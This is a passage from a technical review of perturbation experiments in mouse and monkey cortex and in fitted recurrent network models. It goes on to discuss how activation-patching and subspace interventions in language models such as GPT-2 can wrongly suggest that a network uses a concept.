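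The activity that drives the upcoming lick quickly returned after one-sided silencing. It did not return, on average, after two-sided silencing, and the mice then licked in random directions. After one-sided silencing, the missing information must therefore have come from the intact hemisphere. In mice whose corpus callosum, the main connection between the hemispheres, had been cut, each hemisphere could still maintain a plan by itself.

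This kind of recovery takes more than a simple connection between two copies. Suppose each hemisphere stores the plan as the number 1, and at every step each value moves 10% of the way toward the other. If an experimenter resets one side to 0, both sides end up at 0.5, so the damage spreads to the healthy copy. In the mice, activity in the undisturbed hemisphere stayed largely the same. Attractors could explain this if each hemisphere has one stable state for each choice. A modest signal from the intact side can then tip the silenced side into the correct basin, while the intact side stays in its own basin despite the pull from the silenced side.

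In the two-sided experiment, the licks were random on average, but activity in premotor cortex still predicted which way the mouse would lick on individual trials. If silencing had merely disabled the circuit, the activity should no longer have predicted the lick direction. But the experimenters did not choose which plan the circuit settled into, so the relation is a correlation.

Other areas can also take over gradually. Sato, in *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, silenced one side of the secondary motor cortex in mice on several days. This at first impaired eye movements toward the opposite side, but the effect was much smaller after several days. Neurons in the intact hemisphere had also become less selective for movements toward the side opposite them. Silencing both sides abolished the recovered movements. Averaging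 over all the days would therefore have underestimated how much the mice originally relied on the silenced side.

### Stimulating prefrontal cortex during a memory

It is often hard to tell whether a memory recovered or was never disturbed. In *Robustness of working memory to prefrontal cortex microstimulation* (2025), Soldado-Magraner, Minai and colleagues trained two monkeys to remember which of four targets had flashed, wait more than a second and then look toward that target. During the wait, the researchers stimulated the prefrontal cortex for 150 milliseconds through one or two electrodes, using 25 patterns in all.

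Immediately afterwards, activity had changed at more than half of the recorded sites, and about 13% were still affected at the end of the period analysed. The monkeys' eye movements were as accurate as before and they made no more errors, but they reacted about three milliseconds later (184 instead of 181).

The researchers compared two four-dimensional subspaces. The dominant subspace contained the largest shared fluctuations on normal trials, while the memory subspace contained stable information about the target. The table shows how often stimulation significantly moved the state in each subspace, across all combinations of pattern and target.

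| Subspace and time | Monkey W | Monkey S |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant, just after stimulation | 74% | 100% |
| Dominant, end of the period | 15% | 19% |
| Memory, just after stimulation | 25% | 12% |
| Memory, end of the period | 1% | 0% |

The contrast is partly built into the method, which defined the memory subspace by using trials with stimulation to find dimensions that stimulation did not affect. The finding is that such dimensions exist and hold about 75% of the variance related to the target.

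Even there, stimulation affected the memory. A fixed decoder (chance accuracy 25%) identified the target from monkey W's memory subspace on 57% of trials before stimulation, 48% just after and 54% at the end. For monkey S, accuracy fell from 57% to 39% and stayed there, although the last figure is imprecise and comes from only four stimulation patterns. Since the monkey's behaviour did not suffer, it probably had access to information that this decoder missed.

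Soldado-Magraner and colleagues leave three explanations open. Another area, such as the opposite hemisphere, may have restored the memory. Enough information may have survived in other dimensions of the same population's activity. Or the disturbed dimensions may have little influence on behaviour even though they are informative, as in motor cortex. The researchers never stimulated both hemispheres at once, so they could not run the test that settled the question in mice.

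The paths after stimulation are evidence against a separate stable state for each target. Some pushes moved the state toward the region for a different target, but it did not settle there, and the monkeys did not tend to look at the wrong target. Instead, the state tended to move toward where normal activity ends up late in the wait, as it would with a point attractor.

Brief stimulation may also be too weak a test. In other studies, stimulating this area throughout the wait, or inactivating it with drugs, did impair memory-guided behaviour. A long stimulus gives the rest of the brain less chance to correct the disturbance, much as a clamp does in a simulated network.

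### What simulations control and brain experiments do not

O'Shea and colleagues recorded 205 to 246 neurons around each laser site by moving the electrodes over many sessions while keeping the laser in place. These neurons are a tiny fraction of motor cortex, so nobody can check whether the full perturbed state was on the manifold.

The light-sensitive proteins used in the motor cortex and hypothalamus experiments can only excite the neurons that contain them, but moving from one natural state to another usually means raising some neurons' activity and lowering that of others. Even the precisely targeted holographic experiment directly raised the activity of five neurons and relied on the circuit to change the rest.

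Experimenters can't repeat the exact same trial in a brain with and without a perturbation, so they compare averages over different trials. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues had roughly 20 to 30 trials for each combination of target and stimulation pattern, so natural variation between trials could hide a small shift in the remembered location.

Electrical pulses swamp the recording, which can hide the first moments of the neural response. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues discarded everything from the start of stimulation until 50 milliseconds after it ended, so they would have missed any response that ended within that window. O'Shea and colleagues developed a method to recover spikes during stimulation, but in 15 of their 21 sessions each pulse briefly overloaded the recording equipment.

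In a simulation, an experimenter can replay the same inputs, freeze the weights, or clamp a coordinate for the readout alone. In an animal, other brain areas, the senses and the moving body all respond to the perturbation, and the connections may change over several days.

A model fitted to normal activity can partly replace the missing copy. Vinograd and colleagues gave their fitted model the same series of pulses as the mice, and its activity built up similarly to the activity in the mice. But a good fit to normal activity doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. In the motor cortex study, the standard linear model and the balanced network fit normal activity about equally well, but only the balanced network correctly predicted that the laser's effect would fade quickly.

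## When the decoded coordinate is not the one that drives the decision

A model fitted to recordings lets researchers try pushes that nobody can yet deliver to a brain, such as a push along one exact direction in the activity of thousands of neurons. Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025) built such a model of the premotor area that Li and colleagues had silenced in mice, in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*. In the model, the coordinate that best predicts the mouse's choice had little influence on it early in the delay, while pushes along some directions that carry almost no information about the choice could reverse it.

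### One unit for each recorded neuron

The mice heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds for a go cue and then licked left or right. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues pooled recordings of 7,884 neurons from many sessions and fitted a separate network to each hemisphere, with one unit per neuron. They trained the networks to reproduce each neuron's average activity on correct left trials and on correct right trials.

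The researchers first found three coding dimensions in the recordings. The sample dimension best separates left from right trials around the time of the tone, the choice dimension does so in the last 600 milliseconds before the go cue, and the response dimension just after it. Together they hold about 20% of the variance. The network has these dimensions built into its recurrent weights:

τ dr/dt = −r + φ(J r + I), with J = U A Uᵀ

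Here r is the vector of firing rates, I is the input, τ is 40 milliseconds, and φ keeps each rate within bounds. The columns of U are orthogonal unit vectors. Three are the coding dimensions and the rest are residual dimensions. The units influence one another only through the coordinates Uᵀr, and Aᵢⱼ sets how strongly activity along column j of U drives activity along column i.

With only the three measured coding dimensions, the network reproduced 78% of the variance. When training could also adjust those dimensions, the figure rose to nearly 90%, but the dimensions ended up about 80 degrees away from the measured ones. With residual dimensions added to bring the total to 12, the network reproduced 97% of the variance and its coding dimensions lined up much better with the measured ones. The error on held-out trials was lowest with 10 to 12 dimensions, so the main analyses use ten, three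 coding and seven residual. Even without any perturbation, these results are some evidence that the coding dimensions can't generate the recorded activity by themselves.

### Pushing one dimension at a time

Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues perturbed the network with a 100-millisecond input along one dimension during the delay. They tried strengths of up to 15 in either direction. They withheld the go cue so that the network could settle, and counted a flip if the choice coordinate ended close to its normal value for the opposite choice.

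Early in the delay, a push along the choice dimension moved the choice coordinate only briefly before it returned to its usual path. Later in the delay, such pushes flipped the choice more often. Pushes along a few residual dimensions were generally more effective, although each of these dimensions held only 1% to 4% of the variance and differed little between left and right trials. Some of them resembled known signals, such as activity that ramps up before a movement, but others did not. Five principal components capture over 95% of the variance in the average activity, so an experimenter who kept only those might have discarded the influential directions, much like component 6 in the track-running agent.

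Lasers stimulate neurons rather than dimensions, so the researchers also pushed small groups of units. Pushing the 20 to 30 units with the largest weights in an influential residual dimension flipped the network's choice. Pushing those with the largest weights in the choice dimension reduced the difference between left and right trials only until the pulse ended. Yet the choice units fired at 14 spikes per second during the delay, compared with 4 for the residual units, and their rates differed between left and right trials by 15 spikes per second, compared with 0.3. The two-bit memory network in *Latent computing by biological neural networks* was designed to show the same contrast.

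Random pushes at right angles to all ten dimensions had no effect on the choice, but the model's design nearly guarantees this result. The recurrent weights respond only to the ten coordinates, and a push outside them can change those coordinates only indirectly, because φ is steeper for some units than for others. Across thousands of units, these small changes mostly cancel. The null result therefore can't show that a mouse's cortex is insensitive to all other directions. It is compatible with *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (2025), which concludes that random perturbations are often the most effective way to drive activity in low-rank networks, because a random push can drive plenty of activity without changing which choice the network settles on.

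The comparison between choice and residual pushes has a different weakness, because the researchers matched the pushes by strength rather than by number of standard deviations. Some of the flips may therefore need residual values that the network never reaches naturally.

The list of influential dimensions is also partly arbitrary. If we rotate the seven residual directions among themselves and adjust A to match, J and the network's behavior stay exactly the same. A single influential direction could therefore appear as one column of U or be split across several. The residual subspace as a whole is meaningful, but the number of influential dimensions and the variance of each depend on where training happened to stop.

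### How a small push grows

Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues attribute the flips to non-normal dynamics. Suppose activity along an early direction produces three times as much activity along a middle direction one step later, which then produces three times as much along the choice dimension, and each fades afterward. A push of 0.2 along the early direction becomes 0.6 along the middle direction and then 1.8 along the choice dimension. The same push applied directly along the choice dimension starts at 0.2 and fades. If the boundary between left and right is 1 unit away, only the early push flips the decision.

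To measure how far the fitted networks are from having orthogonal modes, the researchers used the Henrici index:

√(‖A‖² − Σ|λ|²) / ‖A‖

In this formula, ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, and the λ are its eigenvalues. The index is 0 if the eigenvectors are orthogonal and 1 if all the eigenvalues are zero, in which case A only passes activity along a chain. Network B, one of the earlier two-unit examples, scores 0.87. The average over 40 fitted networks was 0.78, so roughly 61% (0.78²) of the squared weight in A is in one-way connections.

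The researchers then rewrote A as a chain of orthogonal patterns in which activity passes only one way. Patterns with positive eigenvalues were active mainly early in the delay, when pushing them strongly affected the choice. Patterns with negative eigenvalues mattered mostly near the go cue. The directions that A amplifies most were largely residual. However, A leaves out the decay of each unit's activity and the slope of φ, so the effects of the pushes are better evidence of amplification than the eigenvalues are.

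The growth ends when the network settles into one of two stable states, one for each choice. The recordings allow a partial check of this because the experimenters delayed the go cue to 1.8 seconds on some trials. Choice activity in the mice had levelled off by 1.2 seconds, as it does in the model. The model therefore combines amplification with attractors, which fits Stroud and colleagues' theory that memories are best loaded along an amplifying direction. According to Ritter and Chadwick (2026), neither attractors nor a feedforward sequence alone can explain how the code for a memory changes over time.

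This account also explains why early pushes along the choice dimension fade. At that stage, activity along other dimensions largely determines the choice coordinate, much as unit 2 restores unit 1 in network C. Late in the delay, the choice coordinate seems to help determine which stable state the network ends in.

### Natural errors and signals from the thalamus

Mice sometimes lick in the wrong direction, and these errors let researchers study natural variation instead of arbitrary perturbations. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues refitted their model to one session with 102 simultaneously recorded neurons. They gave each trial its own constant extra input and kept the recurrent weights the same across trials. A decoder could use these inputs to distinguish error trials from correct ones with over 90% accuracy.

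Moving the input along the decoder's direction turned left trials into right ones, and vice versa. Among inputs of equal strength, those confined to the coding dimensions did not reliably cause errors, but those with a larger residual part did. This suggests that residual fluctuations can cause natural errors. But each trial's input was fitted to the whole trial, including the response, so it may partly reflect an error that had already happened.

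The researchers also added 1,932 neurons from the motor thalamus, which exchanges signals with this part of cortex. Again, pushing the thalamic choice dimension had little effect on the cortical choice coordinate, but pushing some thalamic residual dimensions disrupted it. So in this model, the thalamus can influence a choice through neurons that barely distinguish left from right.

### Stimulating a few neurons in a mouse

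Kayvon Daie, Karel Svoboda and Shaul Druckmann had already found something similar in living mice. According to Medical Xpress' *Neuroscientists identify brain circuit motifs that support short-term memory* (2021), they used light to activate groups of eight neurons in a circuit of about 100,000, which was enough to change the animals' behaviour. Sometimes activating neurons related to one action led to the opposite action.

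In *Feedforward amplification in recurrent networks underlies paradoxical neural coding*, Daie and colleagues proposed an explanation for this. From ordinary recordings, they estimated how much activity along different directions influences the choice. Activity passed through a sequence of directions, from early ones with little information about the choice but a large predicted influence on it, to late ones with a lot of information but little predicted influence. In the stimulation experiments, activity along the early directions triggered activity along the later ones and biased behaviour predictably.

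Stimulating a neuron that is more active on left trials can make a mouse more likely to lick right. Suppose that a positive choice coordinate means left, and that stimulating the neuron adds 1 to this coordinate, but the increase soon fades. The stimulation also adds −0.5 to activity along an early direction, and each unit of activity there eventually adds 4 to the choice coordinate. The lasting change in the choice coordinate is 4 × (−0.5) = −2, which favors licking right.

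These experiments are more convincing than the fitted model because the researchers randomly perturbed real neurons and measured real behaviour, but only if the perturbations affected behaviour through the directions that the analysis identifies.

Each neuron activated by light contributes to several directions, so no group of eight neurons isolates a single direction. Nobody has yet stimulated the influential residual dimensions that the fitted network identified. The two lines of work share authors, including Daie and Svoboda, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

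Small groups of neurons can affect behavior in other areas too. In *Targeted stimulation of motor cortex neural ensembles drives learned movements*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) stimulated about 20 neurons in the primary motor cortex of mice that had learned to press a lever, which produced movements resembling the learned one. They selected the neurons for normally becoming active before the movement starts, not for how well each one predicts a choice.

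### Is the coding account wrong, or the manifold too narrow?

Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues conclude that choice-selective neurons reflect the upcoming decision but do not control it. Their model conflicts with the classical model, in which two competing populations sustain the choice by themselves. In the classical model, a large enough early push along the choice dimension should permanently flip the decision, and a residual push should have no lasting effect.

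It's less clear what should replace the classical picture. Coding accounts may be wrong altogether, and the choice coordinate may be a by-product that nothing downstream uses. Or researchers may have defined the relevant manifold too narrowly, by keeping only the directions that separate left from right trials. Ten dimensions are still very few for thousands of neurons, and the influential residual directions are part of the model's own dynamics, like O'Shea and colleagues' task dynamics space.

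These possibilities would produce different results in a mouse. If the choice coordinate is a by-product, setting it to the opposite value at the go cue should not change the lick, and a residual push should still change the lick when the experimenter clamps the coordinate at its original value. If the manifold was merely too narrow, setting the coordinate to the opposite value at the go cue should often change the lick, and clamping it should weaken or block the effect of a residual push.

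The fitted network can't settle this because it has no separate output for licking. The researchers treated the final choice coordinate as the decision, so their pushes show what determines that coordinate but not whether it drives licking. Still, the results fit the narrow-manifold reading better. Residual pushes count as flips because they move the choice coordinate, and pushes along the choice dimension become effective late in the delay.

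### How far a fitted network can stand in for the circuit

The model's results all depend on how it responds to states it was never fitted to. The main networks learned from two average paths, one for each choice, and a push moves the state away from both. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues found the same pattern in both hemispheres, from different starting weights and with 9 to 13 dimensions. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of training, but all the networks could still share an error.

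*Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics* (Zhang, 2025) tested how serious this problem is by using a 200-unit artificial network, which performed a delayed decision task, in place of the brain. Several "twin" networks then learned to copy its activity unit by unit. They matched it almost perfectly during normal operation, but the same patterned push sent the original and its twins along very different paths. Pushes aligned with the low-rank connectivity that all the networks shared had much more consistent effects. This is encouraging for a model built around low-rank weights, although it doesn't show that recordings can identify directions that carry as little as 1% of the variance.

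Normal activity can fail to reveal anything about the wiring. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two areas, A and B, that are both active on half of all trials and both silent on the rest. In a feedforward circuit, input activates A on 50% of trials, and A always activates B. In a recurrent circuit, each area receives its own input on about 29% of trials, and either area always activates the other, so both are active on 1 − 0.71², or about 50%, of trials. No amount of recording can distinguish the two circuits, but silencing B can, because A then stays active on 50% of trials in the feedforward circuit and falls to 29% in the recurrent one.

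Sourmpis and colleagues then built a feedforward and a recurrent circuit of 500 spiking neurons each, with nearly identical normal activity. They fitted networks to normal trials only, and tested them by activating or silencing area B. One kind of network was generic. The other had four biological constraints:

- Each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets, a rule known as Dale's law.
- Inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area.
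- Neurons communicate by spikes.
- Connections between areas are sparse.

The table shows the distance between the activity of the fitted network and that of the real circuit in area A. Lower is better.

| Fitted network | Feedforward circuit, normal | Feedforward circuit, perturbed | Recurrent circuit, normal | Recurrent circuit, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
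| All four constraints | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Without local inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Without sparse connections | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The generic networks fitted normal trials slightly better than the constrained networks but predicted perturbed trials far worse. Their predictions of how much a perturbation would change the frequency of active trials were off by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the constrained networks. Dale's law and local inhibition improved the predictions most. Spikes made no significant difference, and neither did sparse connections. The error in the feedforward circuit was large without sparse connections, but it varied too much between networks for the difference to be significant.

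Sourmpis and colleagues explain that the light targets a particular cell type, so a network with the wrong signs or the wrong long-range connections gets even the first step of the response wrong. By the same logic, other constraints might matter more for other kinds of perturbation.

The advantage was smaller with real data. The researchers fitted networks to 1,500 neurons from six cortical areas of mice that licked when they felt a touch on a whisker, then predicted how silencing each area would change the frequency of licking. The average error was 21 percentage points for the generic networks and 16 for the constrained ones. The researchers could compare only behaviour, because the experimenters had recorded neurons and silenced areas in separate sessions. They also chose the strength of the simulated light that best matched the mice's licking, so the test was not completely blind. A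 reviewer suggested adding perturbed trials to the training data, but Sourmpis and colleagues replied that there were too few and that using them would defeat the purpose of the test.

Knowing which areas connect can also help. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes models fitted to a simulated zebrafish brain whose true wiring is known. An unconstrained model largely missed the input from one population to another and compensated with recurrent activity that the simulated circuit doesn't have. After a strong push, it oscillated when it should have decayed. A model given only a map of which connections were possible recovered their signs and relative strengths, and responded to the push much as the simulated circuit did.

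The model by Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues has few such safeguards. Its units are not divided into excitatory and inhibitory cells, so its predictions for light that excites one cell type are especially uncertain. Each network also covers only one hemisphere. When Li and colleagues silenced one hemisphere, the intact one restored the plan afterward, and it might also undo a residual push that flips the choice in a one-sided model.

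The recorded dynamics may also originate partly outside the cortex. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* reports an experiment on the same cortical area in mice that had to time their licks. Inhibiting certain neurons in the striatum, deep in the brain, paused the cortical activity and moved it slightly backward along its normal path. When the inhibition ended, the activity continued from there. This suggests that the cortex was following a timer elsewhere. In a model of the cortex alone, cortical connections would have to generate that timing.

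The most useful next step would be an experiment in mice that uses the fitted network to choose which neurons to stimulate. Before any stimulation, experimenters would use the network to pick about 20 neurons whose activation early in the delay should reverse the lick, and 20 strongly choice-selective neurons whose activation should not. The technology is close to ready. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* demonstrates a system that monitors a mouse's neurons during a decision and uses their activity to guide the stimulation. With such a system, an experimenter could also wait until the animal is heading for an error and test whether a residual push corrects it.

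## When a change in behaviour does not show use

Suppose experimenters run this experiment in mice, stimulate the 20 neurons that the fitted network picked, and the mice lick the other way. This still wouldn't show that mice normally use that activity to choose. The light might act directly on the output, damage the circuit, or open a pathway that is normally idle. Artificial networks carry a further risk, because experimenters often train a mapping to find the coordinate, and a flexible enough mapping can find almost any concept in almost any network.

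### A push that reaches the output directly

If the readout is linear, a push δ immediately changes the output by Cδ, whatever δ is meant to represent. In the earlier two-unit decoder example, unit 1 carried s + n, unit 2 carried n, and the perfect decoder for the signal s had weights (1, −1). If the output is unit 2's activity and unit 1 doesn't feed unit 2, the network doesn't use s to produce the output. But a push of (1, −1) along the decoder's weights still lowers unit 2, and therefore the output, by 1, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that s controls the output.

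The experimenter can detect this mistake by pushing the state along (1, 0), the direction it moves when s alone rises, and finding that the output stays the same. Timing is another sign, because a direct effect appears at the same step as the push and vanishes when that part of the state decays, as the jump in the oblique network's output did. Kim and colleagues reduced this risk by reading the choice only after their pulse had ended.

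It also helps to choose a test in which the same change should have opposite effects depending on where the agent is. Moving the track-running agent's location forward by 60 units should make the agent stop if it is at 40, because the new location is in the reward zone, but keep going if it is at 100. A push that acts directly on the stop output makes it stop in both cases.

A direct effect can be evidence of use. In network A, the output reads the stored value directly, so changing that value is a fair test of use. The effect is a false positive when the push changes something that the output reads but that doesn't normally vary with the concept.

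### A push that damages the network

Jazayeri and Afraz retell an old riddle about a radio. If removing a transistor adds noise to the sound, is the transistor's function to improve the signal-to-noise ratio? Similarly, silencing one type of cell may slow an animal's reactions even if those cells do not control reaction time. They quote the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz, who wrote in 1968 that it is inadequate merely to report that a treatment affects a task.

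A drop in performance is equally consistent with the network using the concept and with the push damaging the network. If a push moves the network's estimate of the agent's location forward by 10 units, an agent that uses the estimate stops early and misses the reward, but a damaged agent misses the reward too. A drop that grows with the size of the push doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because more damage usually makes performance worse.

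Opposite pushes are more informative. Let E(s) be the change in the average stopping place after a push of size s. For each size, the experimenter can calculate

directional part = [E(s) − E(−s)] / 2

common part = [E(s) + E(−s)] / 2

If a forward push makes the agent stop 9 units early and a backward push makes it stop 7 units late, the directional part is −8 and the common part is −1, which is close to what we would expect if the agent used the concept. If both pushes make it stop 8 units early, the directional part is zero. The pushes have affected the agent, but not in the way we would expect from their decoded meaning. Damage may also scatter the stops without moving their average, so the experimenter should report the spread too.

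### A push that opens an idle pathway

A more misleading failure occurs when a perturbation produces exactly the predicted behaviour by a route that the network doesn't normally use. The best-known example comes from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), which studied subspace patching. In this method, an experimenter runs a network on two inputs and copies the activity along one direction, or within a larger subspace, from one run into the other.

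Their toy network takes a number x, sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with x but does not affect the output, while the second affects the output but is zero for every input. Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter copies activity from a run with input 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A successful swap should also produce 5, but here the third unit, which normally carries the signal, still holds 1.

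Measuring the new state's distance from natural states doesn't reveal the problem here. Natural states lie on the line (x, 0, x), and (3, 2, 1) is about 2.4 away from it. Copying the third unit alone, which seems the more legitimate swap, gives (1, 0, 5), which is farther from the line, at about 2.8.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. When Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone, the model predicts "Mary", partly by tracking the order of the names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying activity along it changes the output as intended. They applied it to a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and to the residual stream, the main channel through which the model's layers communicate. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the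 right name. A reduction above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

| What the experimenter copied | Layer with little role in the task | Main channel |
|---|---|---|
| Activity along the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that site | −8% | 123.6% |

The effect in the main channel passes both checks, so it is probably genuine. In the other layer, most of the effect disappears when the researchers remove a part that can't influence the output by itself. They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing that layer's weights with random ones.

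In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that this is an illusion. They argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of one, and that the cases found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the axes of the toy network's hidden layer makes the illusory direction look like the genuine one. The objection seems right about the toy network, but it doesn't explain why swapping the whole layer in GPT-2 fails.

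An idle pathway can also open without any training. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit with three rectified units that chooses class A if their total activity is positive. They took the average difference between class A and class B states and added it to two class B states. Both switched to class A, one through a unit that class A inputs normally activate and the other entirely through a unit that no natural input activates. Counting only the switches would give a success rate of 100% and miss this difference.

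### How well distance checks work

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether experimenters can detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and set the pathways to stay inactive on every test prompt. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions and could switch the pathways off to see which successes depended on them.

Two common measures of distance from natural states, including the local tangent residual described earlier, did poorly at telling false successes from genuine ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns, and at most 0.62 on a task about singular and plural verbs. False successes were often closer to natural states than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking perturbation can change the decision through a hidden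 pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

They got better results by looking at what happens after the push. Their method clamps every later unit they analyse to the range it occupies in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove some units outside their normal ranges. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the activity back toward natural combinations helped in most of these cases, but not all. Checking that each unit stays within its usual range, as Hawes and Nolan did for component 6, therefore can't rule out an idle pathway.

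Trained directions were especially prone to this error. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways drove units out of range, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural later activity during the search cut this share to under 5%. But with the genuine directions excluded from the search, the penalty only reduced the number of false successes, and nearly all the remaining successes still used the planted pathways.

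In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on later units being out of range. The same check caught 80% to 94% of false successes when planted pathways drove units out of range, but at most 2.6% when they did not. The low rate is therefore only partly reassuring, because the check would miss most unnatural combinations.

### Joining two directions that the network keeps separate

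An intervention can falsely appear to succeed even without an idle pathway. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections. An experimenter copies activity between sentences along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Copying this activity from a sentence about a woman into one about a man can change "is" to "are", as if gender controlled the verb.

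The new neuron plays the same role as the unread unit in the toy network, but here the direction that controls the verb is active in normal operation. The altered state may therefore be one the model normally reaches on other inputs, which makes the error even harder to detect from distance alone.

Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can join two such directions under three conditions. One direction must separate the inputs into two classes, with coordinates above d for one class and below −d for the other. Another must steer the output, giving one answer above a threshold s and the other below −s. The states must also be sufficiently well separated:

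gap / spread > (m + s) / 2d

Here m is the largest size of the steering coordinate in any natural state, gap is the smallest difference between a natural state's coordinate size and the threshold s, and spread is the largest difference within a class along the separating direction. The map has to stretch the difference between classes, which is at least 2d, into a move of up to m + s, without carrying a swap within one class across the gap. The proof does not require the network to connect the two directions.

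They demonstrated this in Pythia-1B, where they made gender appear to control the verb, and in Llama 3.1 8B, where they tested two-digit addition. In the sum 27 + 64, the ones digits produce a carry. Replacing this with the "no carry" value from another sum should change the answer from 91 to 81, and their trained map often achieved this. But removing the two dimensions it had found left accuracy on ordinary sums at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% before. (As with other null results, the model may have compensated for the loss.)

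The researchers found further evidence by moving the state to points throughout the two-dimensional plane and recording the answer at each one. For a genuine feature, natural inputs lie in the regions that produce their own answers. For the carry, the natural inputs all lay in a region where the intervention changed nothing, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer.

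### A mapping that can find almost anything

The more flexible the mapping, the worse this problem becomes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) allows any invertible function between a network's states and an algorithm's variables. It proves that any algorithm for a task then passes the swap test on any network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
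- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

This result is possible because the mapping can do the computing itself, much as an overly powerful decoder can. If every input has its own state, the mapping can act as an enormous lookup table that identifies the input, computes the algorithm's output for it and selects a state that produces that output.

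The experiments show that training can find such mappings in practice. In one task, a network receives four items and must decide whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. In a trained network, swaps with linear mappings worked less well in the third layer, but swaps with nonlinear mappings worked almost perfectly in every layer, so they no longer indicated where the computation took place. Even in untrained networks, the most flexible mappings reached more than 80% accuracy.

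The same researchers then tested language models on the task with two names. Nonlinear mappings reached 100% accuracy in randomly initialised models, which can't do the task. These cases violate the theorem's final assumption, so the problem also arises where the theorem doesn't apply. However, the mappings failed when the test used names absent from training. Success on an untrained network and failure on new examples are therefore the clearest signs that the mapping rather than the network supplies the concept.

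Restricting the mapping to linear functions removes this problem, but as the carry example shows, a linear mapping can still join unrelated directions. It can also miss a concept that the network stores along a curve or by magnitude. There is no agreed way to choose how flexible the mapping should be.

### What applies to recurrent networks

Some of the evidence about direct effects on the output comes from recurrent networks, in experiments that pushed the activity of oblique networks along their readout weights. Damage is a risk in any network. But the patching illusion, the planted pathways and the joined directions come from transformers and small feedforward examples, and the experiments on flexible mappings used feedforward networks and transformers. It is open to argument whether these findings apply to recurrent networks.

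In the two-bit recurrent memory network described earlier, the 100 added neurons followed the stored bits without influencing them. A trained direction could combine those neurons with one that does influence the output, making them appear to control it.

A false success is also harder to produce by accident in a recurrent network, though still possible. A false route has to produce the right behaviour over many steps, not just one answer, and an experimenter can use the same mapping at every step instead of fitting a new one to each layer. If many input histories lead to nearly the same attractor state, a mapping also has less information from which to reconstruct each input.

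How the experimenter chose the coordinate matters at least as much. Hawes and Nolan used principal components and average states at known locations, so they didn't train a direction to produce the stops they were looking for. Csordás and colleagues trained their subspaces to make the swaps succeed, so their results are more open to doubt. However, each swap had to make the network repeat a whole sequence correctly, which is a demanding test.

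### When leaving the manifold is useful

Some off-manifold results are still informative. As the grid of possible outcomes showed, if an unnatural push changes behaviour selectively, the dimensions that made it unnatural probably don't matter for that behaviour. Grant and colleagues point out that an experimenter may deliberately push along directions that seem to have no effect on the network, to test whether they really have none. A network may also respond only to the sign of a coordinate. Changing the coordinate's size could then create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, without undermining the claim that the sign controls behaviour.

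A change in behaviour is most convincing as evidence that the network uses a concept when the experimenter chose the perturbation from natural activity and it works from several starting states. A pathway the network doesn't normally use would be unlikely to produce the right behaviour every time by chance. If the experimenter searched for a perturbation that produces the behaviour, this would not be surprising, because the search selects for perturbations that work through any pathway, including an unused one.

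Someone who only wants to control a network may not care which pathway produces the change in behaviour. Makelov and colleagues make this point about editing facts in language models, where activating an idle pathway is acceptable because the aim is to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. The choice of pathway can also affect how reliable the control is. In an extension of their small circuit, Grant and colleagues found that a push that seemed harmless in one context produced a third, unintended class in another.

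### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer can ask for the following evidence, in this order:

1. A prediction made beforehand. It should specify the direction, size and timing of the change in behaviour, and what should stay the same. The experimenter should also fix the coordinate and any mapping before testing them on new trials.
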